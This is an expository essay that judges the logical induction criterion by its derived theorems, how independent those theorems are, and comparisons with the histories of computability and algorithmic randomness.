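3. But then the probability of $G$ falls below $1/k$ on some day after day $k$, and $A$ is false. This contradicts step 1, so $G$ is true.
4. Since $G$ is true, its probability comes arbitrarily close to 0 on later and later days. Its limit is therefore 0.

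The reasoner ends up certain that a true sentence is false. If the axioms prove only truths, they cannot refute $G$, so the reasoner also violates non-dogmatism. The argument uses only one coherence condition, the one in step 2, so relaxing the other laws of probability would not remove the conflict.

By contrast, a logical inductor over PA has a positive limiting price for $G$, because PA does not refute $G$. That makes $G$ false and $A$ true for some $k$, but the price of $A$ never approaches a dollar. The logical inductor therefore remains unsure about a false sentence forever, while a computable reasoner with Gaifman inductivity becomes certain of one.

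### Caution or a failure to generalize

This caution is arguably a virtue, because the axioms of PA leave open whether PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, so is PA together with the axiom "PA is inconsistent", and logicians study such theories. A reasoner that had become certain of PA's consistency could not sensibly condition on that axiom, because it would have to divide by zero. Closure under conditioning therefore requires the reasoner to keep some doubt about PA's consistency, and Gaifman inductivity forbids that doubt.

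However, mathematicians who ask whether PA is consistent are asking about proofs of ordinary finite length. If a logical inductor's probability for a sentence of this kind converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, the sentence is true. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and PA can verify this by checking the smaller primes. So if PA cannot decide the conjecture, it is true. The same holds for every $\Pi_1$ sentence. A logical inductor's probability for the conjecture might still converge to 0.6, even though the deductive process confirmed every instance it reached.

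A computable rule can avoid these doubts by presuming every $\Pi_1$ sentence true until it finds a counterexample, and in the limit it is right about all of them. The rule is hard to extend to the remaining sentences because no computable reasoner can have both Gaifman inductivity and fully coherent limits. Another way to avoid the doubts is to give up computability. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and others proposed a probability assignment that Garrabrant and colleagues call "quite desirable", but it has no computable approximation.

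Suppose we compare right and wrong definitions only among those that describe computable reasoners with coherent limits. All of these definitions lack Gaifman inductivity, so its absence has probability 1 whether a definition is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the absence does not count against the criterion. If we also include definitions of uncomputable reasoners, the absence can count against the criterion, to the extent that one thinks a right definition would generalize from instances even if that made the reasoner uncomputable. The impossibility theorem cannot settle whether it should, because that depends on what the definition is for.

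Sawin and Demski's theorem rules out certainty about all true universal claims together, but it does not limit confidence in a particular one, so it does not justify every low price. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee a particularly high limiting price for "PA is consistent". Yet we can easily construct a computable market that is coherent in the limit, non-dogmatic and confident of this claim. We take a weighted average of the prices of two logical inductors, giving 1 percent weight to one over PA and 99 percent to one over PA with "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom. The averaged market's limiting price for the consistency of PA is at least 99 cents. The logical induction criterion sets no comparable minimum, and the theorem does not explain why it should not.

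## How many independent successes there are

Garrabrant and colleagues prove 49 theorems about the properties of logical inductors, in twelve groups. Many of these theorems follow from others, and a property adds no evidence if it follows from one we already knew the definition had. The theorems are therefore weaker evidence for the definition than 49 separate successes, which would be overwhelming.

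### What dependence does to the evidence

Suppose we start with a probability of 0.2 that the definition is right, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a right definition would have a certain desirable property with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.5. By the likelihood-ratio test, finding the property multiplies the odds by 1.8. After we find $k$ independent properties of this kind, the probability that the definition is right is

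$$\frac{0.25\times 1.8^k}{1+0.25\times 1.8^k}.$$

Ten independent properties multiply the odds that the definition is right by about 357 and give a probability of 0.99. Ten restatements of one property multiply the odds by 1.8 only once and give 0.31. If the properties are near-restatements, so that once we know the first, each of the other nine has probability 0.99 under a right definition and 0.95 under a wrong one, all ten together give only 0.39. These numbers are invented and only illustrate the effect of dependence.

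The second of two properties depends on the first if every market with the first also has the second, including markets that are not logical inductors. If a bad market could easily have one without the other, each property is a separate test, even if the proofs use similar traders.

### Six theorems from one

Provability induction covers every efficiently computable sequence of theorems or of refutable sentences. Six of the 49 theorems, on consistency and halting, apply it to particular sequences. These six are as follows, for a logical inductor over PA and any computable function $f$.

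| The $n$th sentence | How PA settles it | Price on day $n$ approaches |
|---|---|---|
| PA has no proof of a contradiction in $f(n)$ or fewer symbols | Search all strings up to that length | $1 |
| A stronger consistent theory, such as ZFC, has no such proof | The same search | $1 |
| The $n$th theory in a list of inconsistent theories is inconsistent | Check the proof of the contradiction | $1 |
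| The $n$th program halts, in a list of programs that all halt | Run the program to the end | $1 |
| The $n$th program halts, in a list of programs that provably never do | Use the proof that it runs forever | $0 |
| The $n$th program halts within $f(n)$ steps, in a list of programs that never halt | Run the program for $f(n)$ steps | $0 |

Each of the six theorems concerns sentences that are easy to write down, however long the search or the program they describe takes. The theorems' proofs all begin on two consecutive pages of the appendix. Any market that satisfies provability induction also satisfies these six theorems, so they add no further success.

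The results about halting apply only to lists of programs that either all halt or all run forever, so whoever compiled the list has already done the sorting. Provability induction guarantees nothing for a list that mixes the two kinds. This makes the results less impressive than they sound in light of Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide in general whether other programs halt. Turing's proof also depends on a program that does the opposite of what a proposed tester predicts. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of self-reference may be the real crux of the halting problem, and they address it in their discussion of introspection.

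### What follows from affine theorems

Many of the other theorems follow from *affine preemptive learning*, which extends preemptive learning from single sentences to linear combinations of them. If the market value of each combination $A_n$ will reach a given level on day $n$ or later, its value on day $n$ can't keep falling short of that level by a fixed margin. Similarly, if the value will fall to a given level, its value on day $n$ can't keep exceeding that level by a fixed margin.

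Convergence follows in one step. Suppose every $A_n$ is the same sentence and its price keeps returning to 60 cents. On any day, the price will later reach 60 cents again, so it can't also keep returning to 40 cents. The price therefore converges.

Affine coherence also needs coherent limiting prices. A coherent limiting price is a weighted average over the consistent worlds, so the limiting value of $A_n$ can't be below its lowest value in those worlds. The limiting value also can't be above the highest value that $A_n$ reaches on later days, so by affine preemptive learning, the value of $A_n$ on day $n$ can't keep falling below the limiting value by a fixed margin.

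Self-knowledge follows from affine coherence because the coefficients in a combination may depend continuously on the day's prices. Let $\psi_n$ be the claim that $\phi_n$ costs between 70 and 80 cents on day $n$. Let $t_n$ be a tapered test that is 1 when the price is well inside this interval and 0 when it is outside. Now consider the combination

$$t_n\,(1-\psi_n).$$

If the price is outside the interval, $t_n$ is 0. If it is inside, $\psi_n$ is true and the bracket is 0. The combination is worth nothing in every consistent world, so its market value must approach zero. Therefore, on late days when $t_n$ is 1, $\psi_n$ must cost nearly a dollar. This is half of the introspection theorem, and a similar combination gives the other half.

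Paradox resistance has the same source. Suppose a liar sentence is true exactly if its price is below 80 cents, and a test falls from 1 to 0 as that price rises from 75 to 80 cents. The test multiplied by "1 minus the liar sentence" is worth nothing in every consistent world, but its market value would keep returning to 25 cents if the liar sentence's price kept returning to 75 cents.

Expected values are also linear combinations of prices, with $n$ coefficients of $1/n$ that sum to 1. If $X$ is 1 when $\phi_n$ is true and 0 otherwise, each of the $n$ claims "$X>i/n$" is true exactly when $\phi_n$ is. Their average minus $\phi_n$ is therefore worth 0 in every consistent world, so the expected value of $X$ approaches the price of $\phi_n$. The theorem about weighted sums needs only the additional fact that the rounding error shrinks as $n$ grows.

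The results about expected values are therefore weaker evidence than they first seemed. They hold for any market with affine coherence, given a sensible formula for expected values, and the researchers had been looking for a form of coherence. Even a property nobody was looking for adds no further evidence if it follows from one we have already counted.

The results about beliefs in later prices depend on affine preemptive learning as well as self-knowledge. On day $f(n)$, the market has accurate beliefs about that day's price for $\phi_n$, so a share of $\phi_n$ costs about as much as a bundle that pays out this price. Affine preemptive learning then implies that the two also cost nearly the same on day $n$, and this result is called no expected net update. Garrabrant and colleagues derive self-trust from a version of it that counts only the cases where the later price is high.

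### Properties that need something more

Unbiasedness does not follow from affine coherence, which allows prices of 98, 1 and 1 cents for three equally common outcomes. The other main statistical results, however, follow quickly from recurring unbiasedness. Calibration is a special case. For pseudorandom sequences, suppose a tenth of the sentences are true but the market prices them below 7 cents on infinitely many days. We can give full weight to those days and taper the weight to zero as the price rises from 7 to 8 cents. With these weights, a tenth of the sentences are still true, but their average price is at most 8 cents. The bias would then settle at least 2 cents below zero, which recurring unbiasedness rules out.

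Provability induction is a special case of the result on pseudorandom sequences, so the two can't count as independent successes, one in logic and one in statistics.

The *affine* form of recurring unbiasedness also applies to combinations of sentences that have the same value in every consistent world, even if the axioms don't decide the individual sentences. If such a combination is always worth zero but its price keeps rising above 5 cents, weights that select those days will show a bias. The affine form implies introspection, paradox resistance and the rule that the prices of exclusive and exhaustive claims sum to a dollar. Together with convergence, it also implies that limiting prices are coherent. For example, if $\phi$ and $\psi$ exclude each other, "$\phi$ or $\psi$" minus $\phi$ minus $\psi$ is worth zero in every consistent world, so its limiting price must be zero.

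Non-dogmatism does not follow from convergence, affine coherence, unbiasedness, introspection and self-trust. Suppose that PA with the extra axiom "PA is consistent" is itself consistent, and treat a logical inductor over this larger theory as a market for PA alone. The larger theory agrees with PA on every sentence that PA decides, and every world consistent with the larger theory is also consistent with PA, so the market keeps all five properties. But its price for "PA is consistent" approaches a dollar, although PA does not prove that sentence.

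Closure under conditioning follows only partly from the other properties. Suppose $\psi$ is undecidable and each $\phi_n$ is provable from the axioms together with $\psi$. Then "$\phi_n$ and $\psi$" is equivalent to $\psi$, so affine coherence makes their prices approach each other. Non-dogmatism keeps the price of $\psi$ away from zero, so the conditional price of $\phi_n$ approaches a dollar. But closure under conditioning also guarantees that conditional prices are unbiased on sentences that the axioms decide only when $\psi$ is added, and recurring unbiasedness over the original axioms does not cover those sentences.

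| Property | What it follows from |
|---|---|
| Affine preemptive learning | Its own argument |
| Affine recurring unbiasedness | Its own argument |
| Unbiasedness from feedback | Its own argument |
| Uniform non-dogmatism, Occam bounds, domination of the universal semimeasure | Their own arguments |
| Convergence | Affine preemptive learning |
| Coherent limits | Convergence and affine recurring unbiasedness |
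| Affine coherence | Affine preemptive learning and coherent limits |
| Expected values, introspection, paradox resistance | Affine coherence |
| No expected net update, self-trust | Affine preemptive learning and introspection |
| Calibration, frequencies of pseudorandom sequences | Recurring unbiasedness |
| Provability induction | Affine coherence or recurring unbiasedness |
| Six theorems on consistency and halting | Provability induction |
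| Non-dogmatism for single sentences | Uniform non-dogmatism |
| Closure under conditioning | Partly affine coherence and non-dogmatism |

These derivations are short, but Garrabrant and colleagues don't always use them. For instance, they also give self-contained proofs of convergence, coherent limits and the pseudorandom frequencies, building traders for each. Those proofs are easier to follow on their own, but they make the properties look more independent than they are.

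### Whether the properties are built in

A sceptic could say that even the properties with their own arguments are not separate successes. The criterion covers every efficient betting strategy, so it excludes by definition any fault that such a strategy can detect. The theorems would then be instances of the definition, as "this swan is white" is an instance of "all swans are white". Anyone could produce a fiftieth theorem by thinking of another pattern. (Per Martin-Löf's definition of a random sequence, as one that passes every effective statistical test, invites the same complaint.)

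The framework's flexibility gives this objection some support. In their 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues call the polynomial limit on traders' computing time "not crucial to the definition". The construction would work equally well with traders limited to linear time, but the resulting market would lack some of the desirable properties. The properties a logical inductor has therefore depend partly on which traders the definition allows.

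But the objection overstates what the criterion excludes. A logical inductor may price "1+1=2" at 50 cents on day 1,000, even though a trader can easily detect the fault. The criterion excludes only faults that let a trader make unlimited gains at limited risk, and finding out which faults those are takes work.

A trader with an endless supply of profitable investments may still fail to exploit the market. Suppose it spends a dollar every day on a combination of shares, and can always sell the combination bought on day $n$ for two dollars on day $4n$. By day 1,000, it has spent 1,000 dollars and received 500 dollars from selling 250 combinations. It is 500 dollars short, and its remaining shares may be worthless in some plausible worlds. The shortfall keeps growing, so the trader does not exploit the market.

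Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem with a lemma about *return on investment*. A trader has a return of $\varepsilon$ if, in every consistent world, it eventually makes at least $\varepsilon$ dollars of profit per share it trades. Roughly, the lemma is that if an efficient method keeps producing traders with a fixed return, the number of shares they trade must shrink to zero. Otherwise a manager could run all of them and exploit the market. The manager scales down each new investment so that its unsettled investments never involve more than one share in total, so it can lose at most a dollar.

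The manager must also determine when it can release money for new investments. Suppose the return is 30 cents per share and a trader will trade one share in total. The manager waits until the trader has traded at least 0.9 of a share and has a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. The rest, at most a tenth of a share, can lose at most 10 cents, so the trader keeps at least 10 cents of profit.

Affine preemptive learning is based on this lemma, which nobody could read directly off the definition. The properties are therefore not mere instances of the definition, but this does not make them independent of each other. Once the lemma is proved, convergence and no expected net update need few new ideas.

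The existence of logical inductors is another reply to the sceptic. A criterion that excluded every detectable fault might be impossible to satisfy, and the logical induction criterion would be if traders could switch abruptly between buying and selling. It was not obvious that a computable market could avoid so many faults at once. But this counts as only one success, and it shows that the properties are compatible, not that they amount to good reasoning.

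*Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* doubts that the derived properties of logical inductors are worth much when they hold only asymptotically. On this view, an asymptotic result is encouraging only if good finite results usually accompany it. The post compares logical induction to an exponential-time algorithm for a problem known to have no efficient solution, which would not persuade anyone that the problem is easy in practice. This objection is strongest against claims about practical promise and matters less to someone who wants the definition to describe only long-run belief.

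Unity may also be a merit in itself. In explaining why their framework works, Garrabrant and colleagues emphasize that its experts, the traders, are small. Standard methods for combining experts require each expert to predict the world and give more weight to those that predict well. A trader doesn't have to predict anything, because it can profit from inconsistent prices whatever the sentences mean. Each trader corrects one kind of error in the combined beliefs, and together these corrections produce beliefs that satisfy many relations at once. The mechanism is not specific to arithmetic, so the sentences could also stand for bits in a webcam image.

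A definition whose successes all come from one mechanism has less room for overfitting than one that has a separate clause for each success. We should count this advantage once, in the prior probability. If it raised the prior in the invented example from 0.2 to 0.3, the posterior after ten restatements of one property would be 0.44 instead of 0.31. We can't also treat the ten as independent, since the definition looked unified because they share a source.

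### Which properties add most

The affine form of recurring unbiasedness is probably the best single piece of evidence. It implies calibration, the right frequencies for pseudorandom sequences, provability induction and introspection, and it is hard for a poor reasoner to achieve. It rules out even a collection of separate forecasting methods, each calibrated on its own list of claims, because it also covers combinations of claims from different lists. The researchers had sought calibration and statistical learning, but their desiderata do not include unbiasedness across arbitrary combinations.

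Affine preemptive learning adds convergence and sensible beliefs about later prices. It provides almost no evidence on its own, since a market that never changes any price satisfies it. It is much harder to satisfy when the limiting prices must also be coherent, because no computable market can start with the right price for every theorem and never change it.

Uniform non-dogmatism is easy to achieve on its own, but the market with the extra axiom shows that it does not follow from unbiasedness and timely coherence. The invented numbers give a probability of 0.72 if we count four independent successes: unbiasedness, timely coherence, uniform non-dogmatism, and the part of closure under conditioning that does not follow from the other three. Four may be too many, because the same researchers chose the criterion with several of these properties in mind.

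## Earlier definitions judged by their consequences

Two older cases give us some evidence, which invented probabilities can't, of how reliably good consequences point to the right definition. In the 1930s, logicians gave an exact definition to the vague notion of a calculation that needs no ingenuity, and nearly all of their successors think they got it right. Mathematicians have tried to do the same for randomness since 1919. They now have several good definitions but don't agree that any one of them is correct.

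### How computability won acceptance

An *effective method* is a finite list of exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper can follow, without insight, to reach an answer in a finite number of steps. In 1936, Alonzo Church proposed that the functions of positive integers that have such a method are exactly the *recursive* functions, which logicians define through systems of equations. Turing (1936), in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, proposed that a method is effective if a simple machine can carry it out by reading and writing symbols on a paper tape. The claim that these definitions fit the informal notion is the *Church–Turing thesis*. Emil Post objected that presenting it as a definition, as Church had, "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

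Part of the evidence for Turing's definition of computability is that nobody has found a counterexample. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Turing showed that his machines can compute the digits of pi, of $e$ and of every real root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Every effectively calculable function examined since then has also turned out to be computable by a Turing machine.

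Evidence of this kind had already misled people once. The *primitive recursive* functions, introduced in 1923, are roughly those that a program can calculate if it fixes the length of every loop before starting it. They include addition, multiplication, powers and almost every function that comes up in practice. In 1928, Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that anyone could calculate by rote but that is not primitive recursive. A shorter argument shows that there must be one. A program can list the primitive recursive functions of one number as $f_1,f_2,\dots$, so anyone can calculate

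$$g(n)=f_n(n)+1.$$

But $g$ differs from $f_1$ at 1, from $f_2$ at 2, and so on, so it is not on the list. Someone who had tested the definition in 1925 by checking familiar functions would have found hundreds of successes and no failures. (The argument does not work against Turing's definition, because no program can list the machines that always finish.)

Agreement between definitions is also evidence that they are right. Church's and Turing's definitions pick out the same functions, although Turing described Church's notion as "very differently defined", and later definitions by Post, Andrei Markov and others picked out the same class. Georg Kreisel questioned this evidence in 1965, asking "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Definitions can agree because their inventors all overlooked the same thing.

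Turing's other argument analyzed what a person does when calculating. The person writes symbols in squares on paper, can tell only finitely many symbols apart, and can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. The person also has only finitely many relevant states of mind. Each step changes at most one symbol and depends only on the symbols in view and the current state of mind. Turing showed that a machine can do the work of anyone who fits this description. He answered the worry that a state of mind might be richer than the state of a machine by pointing out that the person could instead leave a written note saying how to carry on. The thesis then depends on whether the description is right. Kurt Gödel later doubted that the number of relevant states of mind has to be finite.

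Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's version. The two definitions define the same class of functions, so any theorem about the functions Church defined also holds for Turing's. Gödel must therefore have preferred Turing's definition because of the analysis behind it, since its consequences were the same.

### How the logical induction criterion compares

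The derived properties of logical inductors are most like Turing's list of computable numbers, but they support their definition less strongly. Each is a case where the criterion could have conflicted with people's judgement and did not. A Turing machine's program is itself an effective method, so nobody doubts that the functions it calculates are effectively calculable, and Turing's definition could only have gone wrong by leaving something out. The logical induction criterion could exclude a good reasoner or admit a bad one. It is also harder to test, because although everyone agrees that addition is computable, nobody can point to an undisputed example of an ideal reasoner about logic and check whether efficient traders can exploit it.

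Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the logical induction criterion, but they do not prove that a differently motivated definition picks out the same markets, so the criterion has no support from agreement between definitions. Gödel said in 1946 that computability was important largely because it did not depend on the formalism chosen. Logical induction does depend on such a choice, since limiting traders to linear time instead of polynomial time gives a different criterion.

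Admitting every computable trader, however slow, would remove the arbitrary limit, but the liar sentences would then prevent any computable market from meeting the criterion. With enough time, a trader can run the market's program, learn the price of such a sentence in advance and place a fixed order on the profitable side, so the continuity condition no longer protects the market. Some limit on the traders is therefore necessary, but this argument doesn't determine where to put it.

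The betting argument is the closest thing the criterion has to a direct analysis. It explains why being exploitable is a fault, whereas Turing explained what a person can do when calculating. An analysis like Turing's would start from a reasoner's limits, such as how many sentences it can consider in a day or how much it can remember, and derive the class of traders from them. The polynomial-time limit on traders doesn't come from such an analysis.

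### Squeezing arguments

Kreisel also found a way to prove that an informal concept and an exact one apply to the same things. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces the method to a paper he published in 1967. It requires an exact condition $S$ that is clearly sufficient for the informal concept $I$, and an exact condition $N$ that is clearly necessary for it. If a theorem then shows that everything satisfying $N$ also satisfies $S$, we have

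$$S\subseteq I\subseteq N\subseteq S,$$

and all three must coincide. The vague concept is squeezed between two exact ones.

Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, explains the method with Kreisel's own example, the validity of arguments whose only logical words are "and", "or", "not", "all", "some" and similar words. Informally, such an argument is valid if no choice of objects and no reinterpretation of its other words makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

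1. If a standard system of rules proves the conclusion from the premises, the argument is valid, because each rule preserves truth.
2. If the argument is valid, it has no counterexample among the natural numbers. For example, "every A is a B, so every B is an A" is invalid, because we can read "A" as "multiple of 4" and "B" as "even number".
3. By a version of Gödel's completeness theorem, every argument without a counterexample among the natural numbers has a proof in the system.

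So the valid arguments are exactly the provable ones, although nobody had said precisely which objects and reinterpretations the informal definition allowed.

Smith warns that the method does not work on raw intuition. Some people would call "the cup contains water, so it contains H₂O" valid and others would not, and no theorem can settle the matter until someone decides that validity depends only on the logical words. Smith believes a similar argument can prove Church's thesis once we sharpen "computable" to mean "computable by a step-by-step symbolic procedure", though in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010) he admits this is a minority view. *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* disputes some of his assumptions.

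A squeezing argument for good reasoning about logic fails if good reasoning depends partly on what a reasoner believes on particular days. Suppose the necessary condition $N$ concerns only the long run, as the logical induction criterion does. A market that reasons well satisfies $N$, and it still does if all its prices are set to zero for the first trillion days. If $N$ implied the sufficient condition $S$, the altered market would also satisfy $S$ and so would reason well, which it plainly doesn't.

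We could follow Smith's advice and sharpen the concept to "reasons well in the long run". Few people would then dispute that coherence in the limit is a necessary condition, but it might be too weak to imply a sufficient one, since the slowed-down market is coherent in the limit and may still fail to recognize theorems in good time. To use the stronger criterion itself, we would have to show that every reasoner who does well in the long run satisfies it, which is the point in dispute. It is also unclear what could serve as $S$. Kreisel could check his rules of proof one at a time, but nobody has a list of obviously good steps for building a reasoner under logical uncertainty.

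### The law that von Mises missed

In 1919, Richard von Mises proposed what *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) calls the first well-known mathematical definition of an individual random object. His *collectives* are infinite sequences of outcomes, such as coin tosses, that satisfy two conditions. The share of heads must approach a limit, and it must approach the same limit in every infinite subsequence that an acceptable rule selects. The alternating sequence heads, tails, heads, tails meets the first condition with a limit of one half but fails the second, because taking every other toss, starting with the first, selects only heads. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) describes the second condition as von Mises's version of the principle that no gambling system can succeed.

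The definition had good consequences, including the classical rules for adding and multiplying probabilities, which von Mises derived from it. Its weak point seemed to be the word "acceptable". *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness II* (2019) reports that von Mises saw no canonical choice of acceptable rules. Abraham Wald showed that collectives exist for any countable set of rules. Church suggested in 1940 that the acceptable rules are the computable ones, so the success of the definition of computability helped to complete von Mises's definition.

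By then, Jean Ville had found a deeper fault. He proved in 1939 that for any countable set of selection rules there is a sequence that passes all of them, with a limit of one half, although the share of heads never falls below one half at any point. Fair coins don't behave like this. Let $S_n$ be the number of heads minus the number of tails after $n$ tosses. The *law of the iterated logarithm* states that, with probability 1,

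$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\frac{S_n}{\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}}=1\quad\text{and}\quad\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{S_n}{\sqrt{2n\ln\ln n}}=-1.$$

The square root is about 2,300 after a million tosses. The lead must therefore keep switching between heads and tails, repeatedly reaching about the size of the square root on each side, but in Ville's sequence tails never lead.

A gambler can profit from this by betting a dollar on heads at every toss, at even odds. The gambler's winnings equal the lead of heads, so they never fall below zero. They also grow without limit if the selection rules include the computable ones. Otherwise the lead would keep returning to some value, say 5, and from some point on never fall below it. Every later toss made at that lead would have to be heads, so a rule that selected those tosses would pick only heads, violating von Mises's condition. The share of heads can still approach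 one half. If heads lead by 1,000 after a million tosses, the share is 50.05 percent. Von Mises's condition rules out a profit that stays above some fixed amount per bet, but this gambler's profit per bet shrinks to zero while the total keeps growing.

The gambler's net worth is bounded below but not above, and the logical induction criterion defines exploitation the same way. Ville's more general gambler, the *martingale*, can vary both its stake and the outcome it bets on.

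The missing consequence counted heavily against von Mises's definition because mathematicians had already proved, without relying on it, that almost every sequence of fair tosses obeys the law. Nobody could say that Ville had invented the standard to discredit the definition. The definition was twenty years old by then, and the rules of probability derived from it had not revealed the problem.

### Passing every test at once

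Someone could have repaired the definition by adding a clause that requires the law of the iterated logarithm, but the next missing law would then have needed another clause. In 1966, Per Martin-Löf instead required a random sequence to pass every effective statistical test. Each test rejects sequences at ever stricter levels, and under fair tossing the probability of rejection is at most 1/2 at the first level, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. A sequence fails if the test rejects it at every level. For example, a test can reject at level $m$ every sequence that begins with $m$ heads, so the sequence of nothing but heads fails. *Martin Löf* (2009) notes that sequences random in this sense obey the law of the iterated logarithm. They also satisfy von Mises's conditions for every computable selection rule.

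The definition resembles the logical induction criterion in form, since each quantifies over a whole class of opponents and names no particular pattern. Claus-Peter Schnorr made the resemblance closer by restating it in terms of gamblers. A martingale is a rule $d$ that gives the gambler's capital, never negative, after each finite string of outcomes $\sigma$, and fairness requires

$$d(\sigma)=\tfrac12\big(d(\sigma0)+d(\sigma1)\big).$$

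The gambler defeats a sequence if their capital grows without limit as they bet along it. The definitions differ in which gamblers they allow and in what counts as winning.

| Definition | Who may bet | What counts as a defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Von Mises, with Church's rules | Computable rules that select tosses | The share of heads in the selection does not approach the overall limit |
| Martin-Löf randomness | Gamblers whose capital a program can approximate from below | Capital grows without limit |
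| Computable randomness | Gamblers whose capital a program can calculate | Capital grows without limit |
| Schnorr randomness | Gamblers whose capital a program can calculate | Capital grows without limit, and fast enough for an effective procedure to detect it |
| Logical induction | Efficient, continuous traders | Plausible net worth is bounded below but not above |

A sequence of coin tosses, unlike a market, does not have to be computable. Martin-Löf could therefore admit every effective test, while Garrabrant and colleagues had to limit their traders' computing time. Martin-Löf's tests include a *universal* one, which rejects every sequence that any other test rejects. The pool of traders in the logical induction algorithm plays a similar role, but it is not itself an efficient trader.

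Schnorr objected that Martin-Löf's tests are too strong. They allow betting strategies in which a program can only approximate the gambler's capital from below. The program's lower estimates keep improving, but it never shows how far they are from the true value, so the gambler may be unable to calculate the next stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* quotes Schnorr's view that a sequence fails to be random only if some effective process makes the failure evident. He thought that a sequence behaves like a random one, and should count as random, if no such process can reveal a pattern in it.

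Schnorr's own definition has problems too. Wang Yongge proved in 1996 that some Schnorr-random sequences are not random even in von Mises's sense, so a gambler can beat them merely by choosing which tosses to bet on. There is also a Schnorr-random sequence whose outcomes at odd places can be computed from those at even places, and vice versa. And Schnorr seems to treat the lack of evidence for a pattern as the lack of a pattern, which many people would reject.

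Schnorr's objection does not carry over directly to logical induction. The market, the deductive process and the trader are all computable, so if the trader exploits the market, anyone with enough time can calculate the trader's highest plausible net worth each day and eventually see it pass any given sum. One can still object that this may take too long to be useful.

### Whether one definition has to win

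Many mathematicians regard Martin-Löf's definition as the right one. *Randomness* (2015) calls this view the *Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis* and compares it to the Church–Turing thesis, as a claim that nobody can strictly prove or refute. Jean-Paul Delahaye presented it in a 2011 chapter as identifying the mathematical notion of a random sequence. Its supporters can point out that definitions based on tests, gamblers and *incompressibility* all pick out the same sequences, just as supporters of the Church–Turing thesis could point to agreement between definitions of computability. A sequence is incompressible if, for some constant $c$ and every $n$, the shortest program that prints its first $n$ bits is at least $n-c$ bits long. A million alternating bits fall far short of this because a very short program prints them.

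Porter (2021), in *The Equivalence of Definitions of Algorithmic Randomness*, denies that this agreement is evidence that the definitions capture the intuitive concept. Schnorr randomness, the rival notion, gives a good reason to agree with him, because it also has equivalent definitions in terms of tests, gamblers and compression. If such agreement showed that a notion is right, both notions would be right, which is impossible because they classify some sequences differently. In terms of the likelihood-ratio test, agreement is therefore nearly as probable for a wrong definition as for a right one.

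Porter had already rejected the thesis and its rivals in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016), where he proposed to judge definitions by whether they capture a notion of being typical "almost everywhere". Many theorems of analysis hold for almost every number, with a negligible set of exceptions. For example, a function whose total rise and fall is finite has a slope at almost every point. The points at which all computable functions of this kind have a slope are exactly the Martin-Löf random numbers. A similar theorem about a narrower class of functions gives exactly the Schnorr random numbers. Each definition is the right one for its own theorem, and neither result shows that the other definition is wrong.

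So far, logical induction looks more like randomness than computability. If it were like computability, people who start from quite different ideas about good reasoning should arrive at the same markets, and the exact limit on the traders' computing time should not matter. Instead, changing the class of traders seems to produce a family of neighbouring criteria, each with many attractive theorems. For example, a criterion that gave traders $n^2$ steps would still make markets learn the patterns that such traders can find, and those markets could also be calibrated, coherent and cautious. Derived properties that all these criteria share are good evidence against definitions outside the family, but they can't show that polynomial time is the right limit.

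## Unwelcome consequences at finite times

Limiting the traders to $n^2$ steps and limiting them to polynomial time give different criteria, but under both, what a market does on a finite number of days doesn't affect whether it qualifies. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for their criterion in a theorem called *closure under finite perturbations*. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. A logical inductor therefore remains one if the price of every sentence is set to zero on day 23.

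### Why a ruined day doesn't count

To see why, suppose an efficient trader exploited the ruined market. We can make a copy of this trader that operates in the original market and does nothing on day 23. Wherever the first trader looks up a price from day 23, the copy uses zero. On every other day, the two traders place the same orders at the same prices, so their net worths differ only by what the first trader made or lost on its day 23 order. That order contains finitely many shares, each worth at most a dollar, so the difference is bounded. Since the first trader has limited losses and unlimited gains, the copy does too. The copy therefore exploits the original market, which no efficient trader can do.

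A trader that buys a million shares of "1+1=2" for nothing on day 23, the ruined day, makes a million dollars. But it cannot do this again the next day, and exploitation requires unlimited gains. Even a trillion ruined days in a row would not amount to exploitation, because a trillion finite profits add up to a finite profit.

The published algorithm would also recover if someone corrupted its records on day 23 and it continued from them. It limits the pool's gains on day $n$ to $2^{-n}$ dollars whatever the earlier prices were, so the pool can gain at most $2^{-23}$ dollars in total after day 23.

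The obvious extension of Cromwell's rule forbids assigning a probability of 0 or 1 to any sentence that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The ruined market breaks this rule, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that logical inductors do not obey it. For a while, a logical inductor may be completely certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four, which is false. They add that it always corrects such errors eventually.

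### No guarantee about any single price

The theorem also implies the stronger result that, for any finite list of sentences and days and any rational prices between 0 and 1, some logical inductor assigns exactly those prices to those sentences on those days. Nobody could therefore tell from a market's prices on the first million days whether it is a logical inductor.

It follows that no theorem about all logical inductors can restrict the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. The derived properties therefore have to be asymptotic, and more work on the proofs would not change that. For example, the claim that every logical inductor learns some pattern within $10^{100}$ days is false, since someone could change the prices on those days in any market that did, and it would still be a logical inductor.

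People usually want to know about single sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claim "prg(32)=17", where prg is now an arbitrary slow program. They relate it to sequences that their theorems cover, such as "prg($n$)=17" and "prg(32)=$n$", for $n=1,2,3,\dots$. They write that the market will "hopefully" have reasonable beliefs about the claim before it has the resources to run the program on 32. The theorems don't guarantee this, because they concern late members of each sequence, and this claim may come too early.

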